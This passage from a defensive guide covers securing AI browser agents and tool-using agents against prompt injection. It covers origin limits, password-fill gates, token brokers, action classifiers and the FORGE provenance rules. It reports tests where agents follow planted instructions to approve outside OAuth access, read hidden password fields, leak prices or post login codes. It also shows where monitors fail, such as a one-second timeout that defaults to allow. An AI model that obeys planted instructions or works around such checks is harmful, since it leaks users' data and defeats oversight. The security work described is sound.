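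Google has published no error rates for the critic. Because the critic is a language model, its judgement is also less predictable than a comparison of origins. Parker describes other layers, including a classifier that searches pages for planted instructions and a step that asks the user to confirm purchases and messages. Chrome might therefore ask the employee before posting the answer, but the prices could still leak if she didn't read it closely.

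### What Chrome enforces now

Parker says that Google's first release used a simpler version of the design that tracked only the read-writable set, and that Google planned to adjust the limits after seeing how they affected users' tasks.

He does not specify how this version treated a site that the agent only needed to read. If Chrome added every site the agent visited to the writable set, it would allow all six transfers in the three-site task. If Chrome instead left reading unrestricted, the agent could still write only to the forum, but it could read data from any page or frame it encountered. Either version would give less protection than the two sets together.

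In the University of Washington tests, Chrome with Gemini still read the test frame from another origin weeks after Parker's post. This is consistent with a partial release, but the read-only limit may have been in place, because the gating function could have classified the frame as relevant to a question about the page.

Public code offers some later evidence. Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, includes a file of default settings for the agent. A copy from June 2026 contains these:

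| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Check when the agent moves from one origin to another | On |
| Ask the user before opening sensitive sites | On |
| Confirm before opening a new origin | Off |
| Apply the limits to whole sites instead of exact origins | Off |
| Hide frames from other sites in screenshots | On, but as part of a screenshot method that is itself off |

With these defaults, Chrome checks moves between origins but does not seem to ask for confirmation of each new origin. According to comments in Chromium's source code, when the confirmation setting is on, Chrome can ask either a server or the user to confirm a new origin. The comments also describe a trial mode in which Chrome asks the server but only records the answer, much like AWS's `LOG_ONLY` mode for policies. Google can change these settings remotely for some or all users, so a particular copy of Chrome may behave differently.

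In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that Google was limiting the agent to origins strictly relevant to the immediate task and that the critic vetoed actions that did not match the user's goal. He did not mention the read-only set, so it remains unconfirmed whether Chrome now enforces both sets.

A company can test this with pages like those about Alice. An administrator places a harmless code word in a frame from an unrelated origin and gives the agent a task on the surrounding page. If the agent can repeat the code word, Chrome has not hidden the frame. She can then ask the agent to read one test site and write to another, after placing instructions on the second site that tell it to type something into the first. If the agent doesn't do so, she has to find out whether the browser blocked the action or the model declined it, since only the browser's limit would hold against a more persuasive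 attack.

### Asking before data crosses to another site

Wang and colleagues propose labelling data by origin instead of listing permitted sites. Their system, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and applies the same label to anything the model writes from it. Before the agent writes to a page, SOPGuard compares the data's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it pauses and asks the user.

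The team built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, where it reduced the violation rate on their benchmark to zero. It increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79 per cent, with no statistically significant loss of completed tasks. However, the definition of a violation excludes transfers that the user authorises, so the zero rate doesn't measure whether a busy employee would notice prices in an answer before approving it.

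SOPGuard would ask about both transfers in the forum example, even though the employee requested an answer based on the order system and the tracking page. Chrome's origin sets would allow both without a question. A company could combine the methods by listing permitted pairs of sites. Let L be the origins on the label of the text, d the origin where the agent wants to type it, and F the list of permitted pairs. The policy engine allows the action without asking only if, for every origin a in L,

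a = d or (a, d) ∈ F

Chrome's design amounts to a list F that pairs every readable site with every writable one. The wholesaler could instead permit the pair (carrier, forum) and leave out (order system, forum). The agent could then post a delivery date from the carrier's page on the forum without asking, but would need approval to post an answer that drew on the order system.

As in the inbox example, the order of the steps would matter. With cautious labels, once the agent had opened the order system, even an answer containing only the delivery date would need approval. Using a separate session for the tracking page and the answer would avoid this, if the employee supplied the tracking number herself.

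## Entering credentials: signing in without showing the agent the password

A browser agent often has to sign in before it can post on a forum or download an invoice. If the model types the password, the password has to be in the prompt, and it stays in the agent's history. Wang and colleagues point out that credentials an agent has handled on one site may later end up in a page on another. Chrome avoids this by letting its password manager fill in the password.

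### Chrome's sign-in step

According to Parker, Chrome's agent asks the user to confirm before Google Password Manager signs in to a site, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords. The table shows one sign-in step by step, based on Google's description and how sign-in forms normally work.

| Step | Who has the password | What the model has |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes signing in to a site | The password manager | The site's address |
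| Chrome asks the user | The password manager | Nothing new |
| The password manager fills in the form | The password manager and the open page | Possibly the page, with dots in the password field |
| The browser submits the form | The site's server too | Nothing new |
| The site starts a signed-in session | No one new | The account's pages, and the ability to click and type in them |

Chrome may let Gemini sign in to a site without asking the user each time. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a list of sites that the user has allowed Gemini to sign in to automatically. The permission applies to any later task until the user deletes the site from the list.

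Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can also use Chrome's saved passwords with the user's permission. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that Google initially limited this to the United States. When Spark works in a remote browser instead of the user's own, it stops at a sign-in page and waits for the user to sign in.

### Passwords behind dots

A password kept out of the prompt during storage and filling can still be exposed if the agent can read it from the page. In their browser tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner also asked each agent what a user had typed into a form. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome both reported the contents of a password field that showed only dots on the screen. The page's underlying data still contains the text behind the dots. Claude said it had used a tool that reads this data, although a model's account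 of its own behaviour is not always reliable.

Chrome with Gemini and Perplexity Comet read ordinary text fields but not password fields. As in the frame tests, it is unclear whether the software or the model blocked access to the password fields. The tests used text that a user had typed, so they did not test password managers. But a field filled by a password manager contains the password in the same way, so an agent that can read a typed password can probably read a filled one too.

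The browser should remove the values of password fields from everything it sends to the model. Many sites also have a button that displays the password as ordinary text, so the browser has to keep track of which field it filled and remove that value even if the page changes the field's type. Having the browser submit the form before the agent receives the page again would prevent most of the remaining exposure.

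### Rules for a sign-in gate

A sign-in gate is the check that decides whether the password manager may fill in a password for an agent. It needs four rules.

**The site must match exactly.** Chromium Blog (2008) describes Chrome's original rule, under which the browser supplies a password only to a page with the same origin as the page where it was saved. A password saved on an https page therefore does not go to an http page, where somebody on the network could intercept it. Comparing origins also keeps the password from a look-alike address that a model might mistake for the real one. The browser has to supply the page's origin for this comparison. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed standard for signing in agents, follows the same principle by having trusted software determine the site, so the agent cannot choose it.

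**The agent must sign in only to accounts the task needs.** If an employee asks for a summary of a public page, nothing on that page should be able to make the agent sign in to her bank. Before the agent reads any web content, the software can list the accounts the task needs.

**Sensitive accounts need a new approval for each sign-in.** A standing permission may be acceptable for a carrier's tracking site but not for a bank. The approval prompt must appear in a part of the browser that the agent can't click. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend reserving certain sensitive actions for real users in this way.

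**The model never types a secret.** The password manager fills the field itself, and if it has no saved password, the user takes over.

Let o_a be the origin saved with account a, p the origin of the open page and T the accounts that the task needs. Let G be the accounts with a standing permission and H the sensitive accounts. The gate refuses to fill in the password unless

p = o_a and a ∈ T

If both conditions hold, the gate fills in the password without asking only if a is in G and not in H. Otherwise it asks the user. Suppose the wholesaler's employee asks her agent to download the carrier's latest invoice and pay it from the company's bank account, and she has given standing permission for every account:

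| Page the agent has opened | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The carrier's sign-in page | Fill in | The origin matches, the task needs the account, and it is not sensitive |
| A copy of that page on another host | Refuse | The origin does not match |
| The payroll system | Refuse | The task does not need it |
| The bank | Ask | The task needs it, but it is sensitive |

Chrome covers part of this by checking whether a new site is relevant to the task and by asking the user before it opens sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services. This prompt may protect a bank account even after the user has granted automatic sign-in. But Google's examples of sensitive sites do not include mailboxes, which can receive login codes and password reset links for many other accounts, so a company should add its mail service to H.

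### What a signed-in agent can do

Hiding the password protects against someone copying it and using it elsewhere. It does not restrict what the agent does in the account, since the site treats every request in the session as coming from the user. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that agents cannot read the browser's password store directly, but they can sign in with autofill and act in sessions that are already open. According to Google, auto browse can use sites the user is already signed in to. The agent needs no password for these sites, so a gate that checks only sign-ins would not run there.

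In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested what an agent did when an outsider had added a note to a page it read. In one test, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. The note linked to the billing service's own consent page. The agent followed the link and approved an outside application's access to the account, which the user had not asked for. In a second test, the user asked the agent to complete the pending setup tasks in a guide. The agent registered an outside address from the note, to which the service would then send the account's billing events. The user had not chosen that address.

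Without a defence, the agents, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, carried out the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs attempted the action. After Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise such a grant, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded.

The exact-site rule would not have helped, because the agent used the service's genuine page. Even after the employee signs the agent out, the outside application keeps its access until someone removes it.

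Hossen's defence has the service itself check each request. Before the agent starts, software records which grants the user's task authorises, including the application, the account and the scope of access. The service rejects any other request. With this check in place, the agents still tried to complete the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs, and the service rejected every attempt. It accepted the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it. Checking the account was also useful, because when the task named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong one in all 5 runs, though GPT-5.5 never did.

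These results come from a test server that treated every request as coming from the signed-in user and never asked for the password again. A real service might ask for it before granting new access, but an agent with standing permission to sign in could perhaps pass that step too. Hossen's check also requires the service to receive the record of what the task authorises, so a company cannot add the check to an outside service by itself. The company could make its own browser or gateway refuse consent pages and changes to security settings during an agent's session. Such a rule would also have helped in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, a demonstration in which Comet changed the password of a signed-in password manager account and sent out the account's recovery data.

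Data can also leak within one site, where comparing origins does not help. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a social network on which a direct message leads the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into her public profile. To stop this, the service or browser needs data on which fields other people can read.

### A broker for tool credentials

Tools that call a service directly usually send an access token instead of a password. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting applications access, the user approves a request on the service's own page. The service then issues a token limited to certain scopes, such as reading files. It may also issue a refresh token, which software can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

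A token broker stores these credentials and gives the agent's software only what it needs for the current call. AWS sells one as AgentCore Identity. Its documentation describes roughly this sequence:

1. The agent's software requests a token. AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token* lists the fields of the request, which include the agent's identity token, the service's registered name and the scopes.
2. If the user has not yet approved the access, the software shows her a link to the service's consent page.
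3. AgentCore stores the resulting tokens in a vault. AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology* says that only the combination of agent and user that obtained a credential can access it.
4. AgentCore returns an access token. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says the design helps ensure that agents never have direct access to refresh tokens or other long-term secrets.
5. The tool's code sends the access token to the service with its request.

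In a sample from AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token*, the developer writes the scope into the code, so the model cannot request a broader one. The sample function is named `write_to_google_drive`, but its scope covers only reading file metadata. If a model called the function to write a file, Google Drive should refuse, because the service applies the token's scope.

An administrator can also limit which credentials each agent can fetch. AWS's *Scope down access to credential providers by workload identity* says rules can cover individual services, but its sample rules specify only the agent and the vault. Anyone who adapts them should add the service, then test that a calendar agent cannot get a mail token.

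For some calls, the software can also name the one server that should accept the token. Servers can then reject tokens meant for other servers, which limits what a dishonest server could do with a token it received.

### How short and narrow the permission is

Access tokens often last one to two hours, according to AWS, while refresh tokens last about 30 days by default. While the vault holds a valid refresh token, AgentCore issues new access tokens without asking the user for consent again. A stolen access token therefore soon expires, but the agent can keep working in the account for about a month after a single approval. For a sensitive service, the developer can set `forceAuthentication` to true, which deletes the stored refresh token and makes the user approve again.

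AgentCore returns the access token to the agent's code. So does a similar vault from Auth0, an identity company, which lets agents call services while the user is away. The token need not enter the prompt, but careless code could write it to a log or include it in a tool result. A stricter broker makes the call itself. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a test of Corvic Security Vault in which the agent's code gave only the name of a connection, and the vault completed the authenticated call. The agent's code never held a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received none. The test used the authors' own account and read-only requests. According to the paper, the remaining risk lies in overly broad permissions and in deciding which actions to authorise.

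*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, similarly concludes that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular request. The main gaps it identifies are enforcement at runtime and limits on the combined effect of a series of permitted calls. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* adds that agent software still lacks standard practices for protecting credentials, and that sharing secrets among several agents makes it hard to keep each agent's permissions narrow.

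### A mailbox token that can send and one that can only read

Suppose the wholesaler's employee asks for a summary of her unread mail, and one message contains an outsider's planted instructions to email him next quarter's prices. This constructed comparison assumes that the company has no other rules for the mail tool:

| Action | Token for reading and sending | Token for reading only |
|---|---|---|
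| Summarise the unread mail | Works | Works |
| Email the prices to the outsider | Works | The mail service refuses |
| Answer a customer's delivery question | Works | The agent can only draft an answer for the employee to send |
| Read a login code in the mailbox | Works | Works |
| Put text from an email into a web address | Works if the agent has a web tool | Works if the agent has a web tool |

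The read-only token lets the agent write the summary but not send the email, even if the model follows the planted instructions. The mail service enforces the token's scope, so the email is still blocked if the agent writes a script that bypasses the company's gateway.

If the employee then wants the agent to answer the customer, the broker could issue a second token for sending. A typical sending scope would cover any recipient and any text, so a one-hour token would let the agent send many other messages. It would be safer for the mail tool to hold the token instead of giving it to the agent, send only the reply the employee approved, and then discard the token. If the agent must send without approval, the company still needs the reader check for each message.

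The read-only token does not protect the login codes. Hossen cites a case in which a browser agent, asked to summarise a public page, read a one-time password from the user's signed-in mailbox and posted it on that page. A mail tool could reduce this risk by withholding messages that contain login codes or reset links, or by giving the agent access only to a folder of customer mail.

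## Detecting prompt-injection flows and deciding when to ask a person

A read-only token keeps an agent from emailing out the price list, but an employee who wants the agent to answer her mail has to let it send messages. The company then has to distinguish the few tool calls caused by planted instructions from the many she wanted. Software can scan the text the agent reads for such instructions, check whether an action fits the user's task, or examine the record of what influenced the action.

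| Detector | What it examines | At the wholesaler | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | Text from a tool, before the model receives it | Flags the outsider's email because it contains instructions for an agent | Planted text that resembles an ordinary request |
| Task-adherence check | The proposed call and the user's request | Flags a message to the outsider, because the employee asked for a summary for her manager | A call that fits the task but has the wrong content |
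| Provenance rule | The recorded events that led to the call | Blocks an outside message that depends on both the outsider's email and the price file | Leaks that involve no untrusted content, and events missing from the record |

Content classifiers and task-adherence checks usually rely on trained models, so they sometimes make errors. A provenance rule always gives the same answer for the same record, but it depends on the record being complete.

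### Classifiers on incoming content

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, can run classifiers at four points: on the user's input, on a proposed tool call, on the tool's response and on the final answer. An outsider's email enters the prompt in a tool response, so a classifier for planted instructions has to run there. In an example in Microsoft's documentation, a developer sets up a control only for the user's input and the final answer, so Foundry scans neither the tool calls nor the responses. Microsoft's Spotlighting feature helps detect planted instructions, but it does not yet work for agents, and adding it to an agent's settings has no effect.

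When a classifier flags an email, the software can withhold the email or pass it on with a warning. Claude Code does the latter, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A probe scans tool results and, if it finds a likely injection, adds a warning that tells the model to keep to the user's request. The agent can still answer a genuine delivery question in the flagged email, but it may ignore the warning.

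The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* notes that attackers who adapt have defeated many published detectors. A classifier can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but a company still needs to check the agent's actions.

### Judging whether an action fits the task

Microsoft's Task Adherence service compares a planned tool call with what the user asked for. The developer sends it the list of tools and the conversation, including earlier tool calls and results. The service returns `taskRiskDetected`, which is true or false, and gives a reason if it is true. Microsoft's documentation includes these two examples:

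- A user asks for a new project proposal for a client, and the agent plans to call `share_document`. The service flags the call because the user did not ask the agent to share anything.
- A user asks the agent to write an email about a missed deadline, and the agent plans to call `send_email`. The service flags the call because the user asked only for the text.

This kind of check also covers the model's own mistakes, since neither example involves an attacker. The developer decides what happens when the check flags a call. Microsoft suggests blocking the call, logging it or requiring approval.

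The documentation gives no error rates. Microsoft has tested the service on English text and warns that quality may vary in other languages. The service returns an error if the input exceeds 100,000 characters, a limit that an agent working through a full mailbox could easily reach. The developer has to shorten the conversation without losing the user's request, and should refuse the call if the service returns an error.

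The conversation includes tool results, so text planted in an email can reach the judge as well as the agent. Anthropic avoids this in Claude Code by sending its action classifier only the user's messages and the tool calls. It also leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. Chrome's User Alignment Critic works on a similar principle.

But the classifier can't determine where an argument came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent tries to act on a computing job that the user never named, and the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. At the wholesaler, the same classifier could not tell whether an address came from the customer list or the outsider's email.

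### Copilot Studio's runtime check and its time limit

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside service for approval. The service may be Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or the customer's own code. Microsoft (2026) presents the check as a way to catch harmful actions that the agent's permissions allow.

Microsoft's guide for developers shows an example request in which a user has asked the agent to email a customer. The agent looked up the customer's address and entered it in the recipient field, but it also added an unrelated outside address to the blind copy field. The service receives the user's message, the recent chat, earlier tool results, the agent's explanation and the full arguments. It returns `blockAction` set to true and a reason that identifies the blind copy address. The agent then stops and tells the user.

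If the service doesn't answer within one second, the agent runs the tool as if the answer were "allow". An overloaded service therefore stops protecting the company, and the user sees no sign of this. The time limit also restricts what the service can do, since a judge that reasons at length may often answer too late.

According to Microsoft's setup instructions, which describe the feature as a preview, an administrator can choose to block the query when the service returns an error or doesn't respond in time. By default, the agent continues. However, according to a note on the same page, the tool runs if no decision arrives within a second, and the note makes no exception for the blocking setting. An administrator who chooses blocking should therefore test it, for example with a service that waits two seconds before it answers. She should also confirm that the agent isn't one of Copilot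 Studio's older "classic" agents, because Copilot Studio skips the check for those.

Some providers don't use all the data they receive. CrowdStrike's product examines only the tool's name and inputs, according to its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*. It could find a suspicious address in a blind copy field, but it can't judge whether the call fits the user's request. Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block" for the whole call, so if a CrowdStrike rule is meant to remove a card number from the text, the product reports the number and lets the call go ahead.

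Some checks let an agent proceed after repeated objections. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system in which code and a second model examine calls that change records. The agent gets two chances to revise a rejected call, and the software then runs its next proposal without checking it. This prevents an overcautious check from stopping the agent forever. In tests of ordinary customer service work, all eight agents completed more telecom tasks with the system, but results on airline tasks were mixed. The team switched off one check for the airline tasks because it had flagged 26 per cent of the transfers to a human in conversations the agent had otherwise handled correctly. A check that protects confidential data should keep blocking the call or ask a person once the revisions run out.

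### FORGE's record of events

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, a system that records messages, tool calls and tool results as events. It links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it, rather than judging the text or the agent's intentions. A tool result depends on the call that produced it. As in FIDES, a model response depends on every message in its prompt.

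The wholesaler's leak would produce this record:

| Event | What happened | Depends directly on | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | The employee asks for her mail to be dealt with and for a sales summary | None | None |
| e2 | The agent calls the tool that reads the inbox | e1 | None |
| e3 | The tool returns the outsider's email | e2 | Untrusted |
| e4 | The agent calls the tool that opens the price file | e1 to e3 | Untrusted |
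| e5 | The tool returns the prices | e4 | Untrusted, sensitive |
| e6 | The agent calls `send_message` with the outsider as recipient | e1 to e5 | Untrusted, sensitive |

The company supplies two of these marks by classifying outside email as untrusted and the price file as sensitive. FORGE works out the others with rules in Datalog, a language for database queries. In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

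```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. This definition is recursive, so it covers a chain of dependencies of any length, unlike the file-history rules in Dogwood. The last line denies any action that sends data outside the company and depends on both untrusted and sensitive input. It applies the three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta to a single call.

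FORGE handles each proposed action as follows:

1. It suspends the call and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every earlier event on which that message depends.
3. It gives the engine the call's arguments, the verified identity of the caller and the chain of events.
4. It runs the call, or blocks it and sends the agent an explanation. As in Cedar, a rule that denies the call overrides any that allow it, but if no rule applies, the company's default decides.

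The rule is less strict than the two FIDES policies together. The agent may send the sales summary to the manager because he is inside the company. For the same reason, the rule would not stop the agent in the earlier inbox example from sending Priya's figures to Marco. It also allows the agent to send prices to the wrong customer if the agent has read nothing untrusted. Label creep remains a problem. Once the agent has read both the outsider's email and the price file, it can't send the outsider even a delivery date.

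FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny never runs, but only if it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant event correctly. It covers several agent frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests. A program that opens a network connection in another way bypasses it. An extra link in the record may cause FORGE to block harmless work, and a missing link can cause it to allow a leak.

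### Attacks stopped by FORGE and the cost

The path rule's own test was small. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise an outside document that contained planted instructions to send out secret merger plans. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent leaked the plans in all five trials. With the path rule, it tried to send six emails to outside recipients across five trials, and FORGE blocked them all. The average time per task rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent made further model calls after a refusal.

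The agent also completed all five harmless tasks under the rule. But in these tasks it summarised an internal report for an internal recipient, so there was nothing for the rule to block. The trials therefore do not show how often the rule would block a legitimate answer to a customer.

For the larger AgentDojo benchmark, the team wrote more detailed rules that trace individual arguments instead of the whole conversation:

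- If untrusted content may have influenced an outbound action, every recipient has to come from the user's request, a company record or another trusted source.
- The user must have asked for that kind of effect, such as deleting something or changing a password.
- The user must have named the target or given a way to select it. If she asks the agent to delete the largest file, the software finds the largest file in the list itself and compares it with the agent's choice.

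Under these rules, the agent can still send the manager his summary after reading an untrusted email, because the employee's request determines the recipient. A message to an address that appears only in the outsider's email would fail. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. In all four configurations, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

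| Additional control | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Attacks succeeded (%) | Average time per run (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 72.5 | 14.1 | 5.93 |
| A model selects the permitted tools at the start | 73.4 | 69.5 | 3.1 | 6.40 |
| FIDES policies in FORGE | 33.2 | 34.4 | 0.6 | 10.18 |
| Argument rules in FORGE | 62.5 | 63.8 | 0.9 | 7.70 |

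The argument rules let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks as the FIDES policies did, with about the same protection. The completion rate was still about 21 percentage points lower than with no additional control. Preselecting the tools lowered it by only about 10 points, but more than three times as many attacks succeeded.

If blocked calls do not count as successes, the argument rules let through 10 of 4,745 attacks. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check.

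The argument rules have a weakness that the benchmark may not reveal. As published, they check where a recipient's address came from but not whether the recipient is allowed to read the text. If a known customer's email contains planted instructions, the rules might let the agent send that customer the prices, because the address is in the company's records. The company still needs the reader check from the Teams rule.

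FORGE's own decisions took well under a millisecond in a separate test with 32 agents running at once. On AgentDojo, the argument rules increased the median time per run by about 6 per cent and the average by about 30 per cent. The two figures probably differ because most runs slowed very little, while refusals added model calls to the rest.

### Fields for a decision log

An investigator who wants to reconstruct a leak needs the same links as the policy engine. The following list combines the parts of FORGE's record with the identifiers in Copilot Studio's requests and the reader sets from earlier cases:

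| Field | What it lets an investigator determine |
|---|---|
| Event ID, time, session ID and step | The order of events, and which belong together |
| User, agent, agent version and trigger | Who or what started the task, and under whose account |
| Kind of event | Whether it was a message, tool call, tool result, decision or approval |
| IDs of the events it depends on | The path from the outsider's email to the message |
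| Source, integrity label and confidentiality label | Whether an outsider could have written the data, and who was allowed to read it |
| Tool name and complete arguments | What the agent tried to do |
| Destination and its readers at that moment | Who would have gained access |
| Answer, rule, rule version and reason | Why the policy engine allowed, denied or referred the call |
| Reviewer, the request as shown, and the reply | What a person actually approved |
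| Outcome | Whether the action took effect |

Many ordinary logs leave out the dependency IDs. Copilot Studio's request format lists earlier tool results with their timestamps, but it has no field that links a result to the argument it influenced. An investigator with only that data has to assume that any earlier result could have influenced the call.

The software should write a log entry before the call runs and add the outcome afterwards. Otherwise, a crash after the call can leave a sent message with no record. The log can identify the price file by its ID, version and fingerprint, since storing the whole file would create another copy to protect.

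Blocking and alerting can also fail separately. Microsoft says that if an administrator has not connected Microsoft 365 to the Defender portal, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but the alerts do not appear in the portal. The company then gets no warning that someone is attacking it.

A log used to develop rules has to include legitimate examples of each kind of action. In FORGE, a model translated an airline's written policy into rules and revised them until they agreed with a language-model judge on every recorded decision. In later tests, one of five rule sets failed all five trials of a task that involved a legitimate cancellation. The recorded cancellations had all been violations, so a rule that was far too strict still agreed with the judge on every one of them.

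### Nine real alerts among about 500 false ones

Suppose agents at a company make 100,000 tool calls, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 90 per cent of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. It produces

0.90 × 10 = 9 true alerts

0.005 × 99,990 ≈ 500 false alerts

Only 9 of about 509 alerts, or 1.8 per cent, are real attacks. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert, she needs 17 hours to find those nine, and she never sees the tenth attack because the detector doesn't flag it.

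Let p be the share of calls that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

When attacks are this rare, catching more of them barely changes the share of alerts that are real. A detector that caught all ten would still raise 510 alerts, only 10 of them real. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 0.5 per cent to about 0.009 per cent.

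Running the detector on fewer calls may be easier. Suppose 2,000 of the calls send data out after the agent has read both untrusted and private content, and these include all ten malicious ones. If the detector's error rates stay the same, it produces 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. A provenance rule can select these calls, and a model or a person can then judge them. This misses attacks that don't send private data, such as deleting a file, so those need their own rules.

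### How people respond to frequent requests

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because if only 10 in 100,000 prompts concerned a malicious call, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99 per cent. Better evidence comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

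The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so real users might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product. But the decline over a session fits the usual explanation of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because almost every earlier one was harmless.

Many users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A company that adds a prompt for every risk may therefore end up with less human review.

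### Claude Code's automatic permission mode

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. Since August 2026, it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a classifier check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, first go through a fast yes-or-no filter. If the filter flags an action, the model examines it again, with reasoning, before deciding.

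Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 by Anthropic staff (%) | Real unauthorised actions missed, of 52 (%) | Synthetic data leaks missed, of 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent figure represents about nine misses, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

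A false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would produce about 400 false alarms in 100,000 calls. But auto mode sends each refusal to the agent, which can usually find another way, so a mistake makes the agent try again instead of taking up a reviewer's time. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if it is running without a user interface.

Later results are better. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more context. In another evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no injection attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence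 of how well the classifier works.

Auto mode now also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Anthropic intends the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to production systems.

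### Which actions merit an approval request

A request is useful when the rules can't settle the question and the person can. If every new reader already has permission, the policy engine can allow the action. If no employee could legitimately approve it, the engine should deny it, since a request would only create a chance to make a mistake. The following division is constructed from the rules in the earlier cases:

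| Action | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft in the employee's private folder | Allow | Nobody gains access |
| Send the sales summary to the manager | Allow | He may read the prices, and the employee asked for it |
| Send prices to an approved partner | Ask | The company permits it, but only the employee can say whether she meant it |
| Pay a new supplier, or give an outside application lasting access | Ask | The action is hard to reverse or has effects after the task ends |
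| Send a password or secret key to an outsider | Deny | No ordinary task requires it |

The software can further reduce the number of requests by asking once about a group of related actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. This suggests that users read plans more closely, but it doesn't measure how well they notice leaks, since they may simply dislike a plan's approach. A plan that lists the files and recipients could therefore be a good place to ask for approval, provided the policy engine asks again if the agent departs from it.

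### What the request should show

A prompt that displays only `send_message` and an email address leaves the employee to work out what the agent is about to disclose. She needs the data, its source and the new readers. Suppose the agent wants to send Otto, the approved buyer at a partner company, a sentence about next quarter's prices:

| Part of the request | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Data | "Our three largest customers will pay about 6 per cent more next quarter." |
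| Source | `prices.xlsx`, marked confidential |
| New readers | Otto, a buyer at a partner company, who can't currently open this file |
| Outside influence | The agent read an email from an unknown sender before it wrote this message |
| Choices | Send this message once, or don't send it |

The policy engine should fill in these details from its log. If the agent wrote them, planted instructions could make it describe the message as a routine delivery update. For a channel or group, the approval request should name the people who would gain access or, if the list is long, give their number and identify any outside guests. For a long attachment, it should show an excerpt of the confidential part, because the first page may contain nothing confidential.

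The approval should cover only the message on the screen. If the agent changes the text or the recipient, or if someone joins the destination channel before the message goes out, the engine has to check again. FORGE can enforce such a limit by recording an approval as an event and requiring the later action to depend on it. In a test with agents that looked up drug information, each new agent session needed its own approval. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still answered all 15 questions correctly, although the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4.
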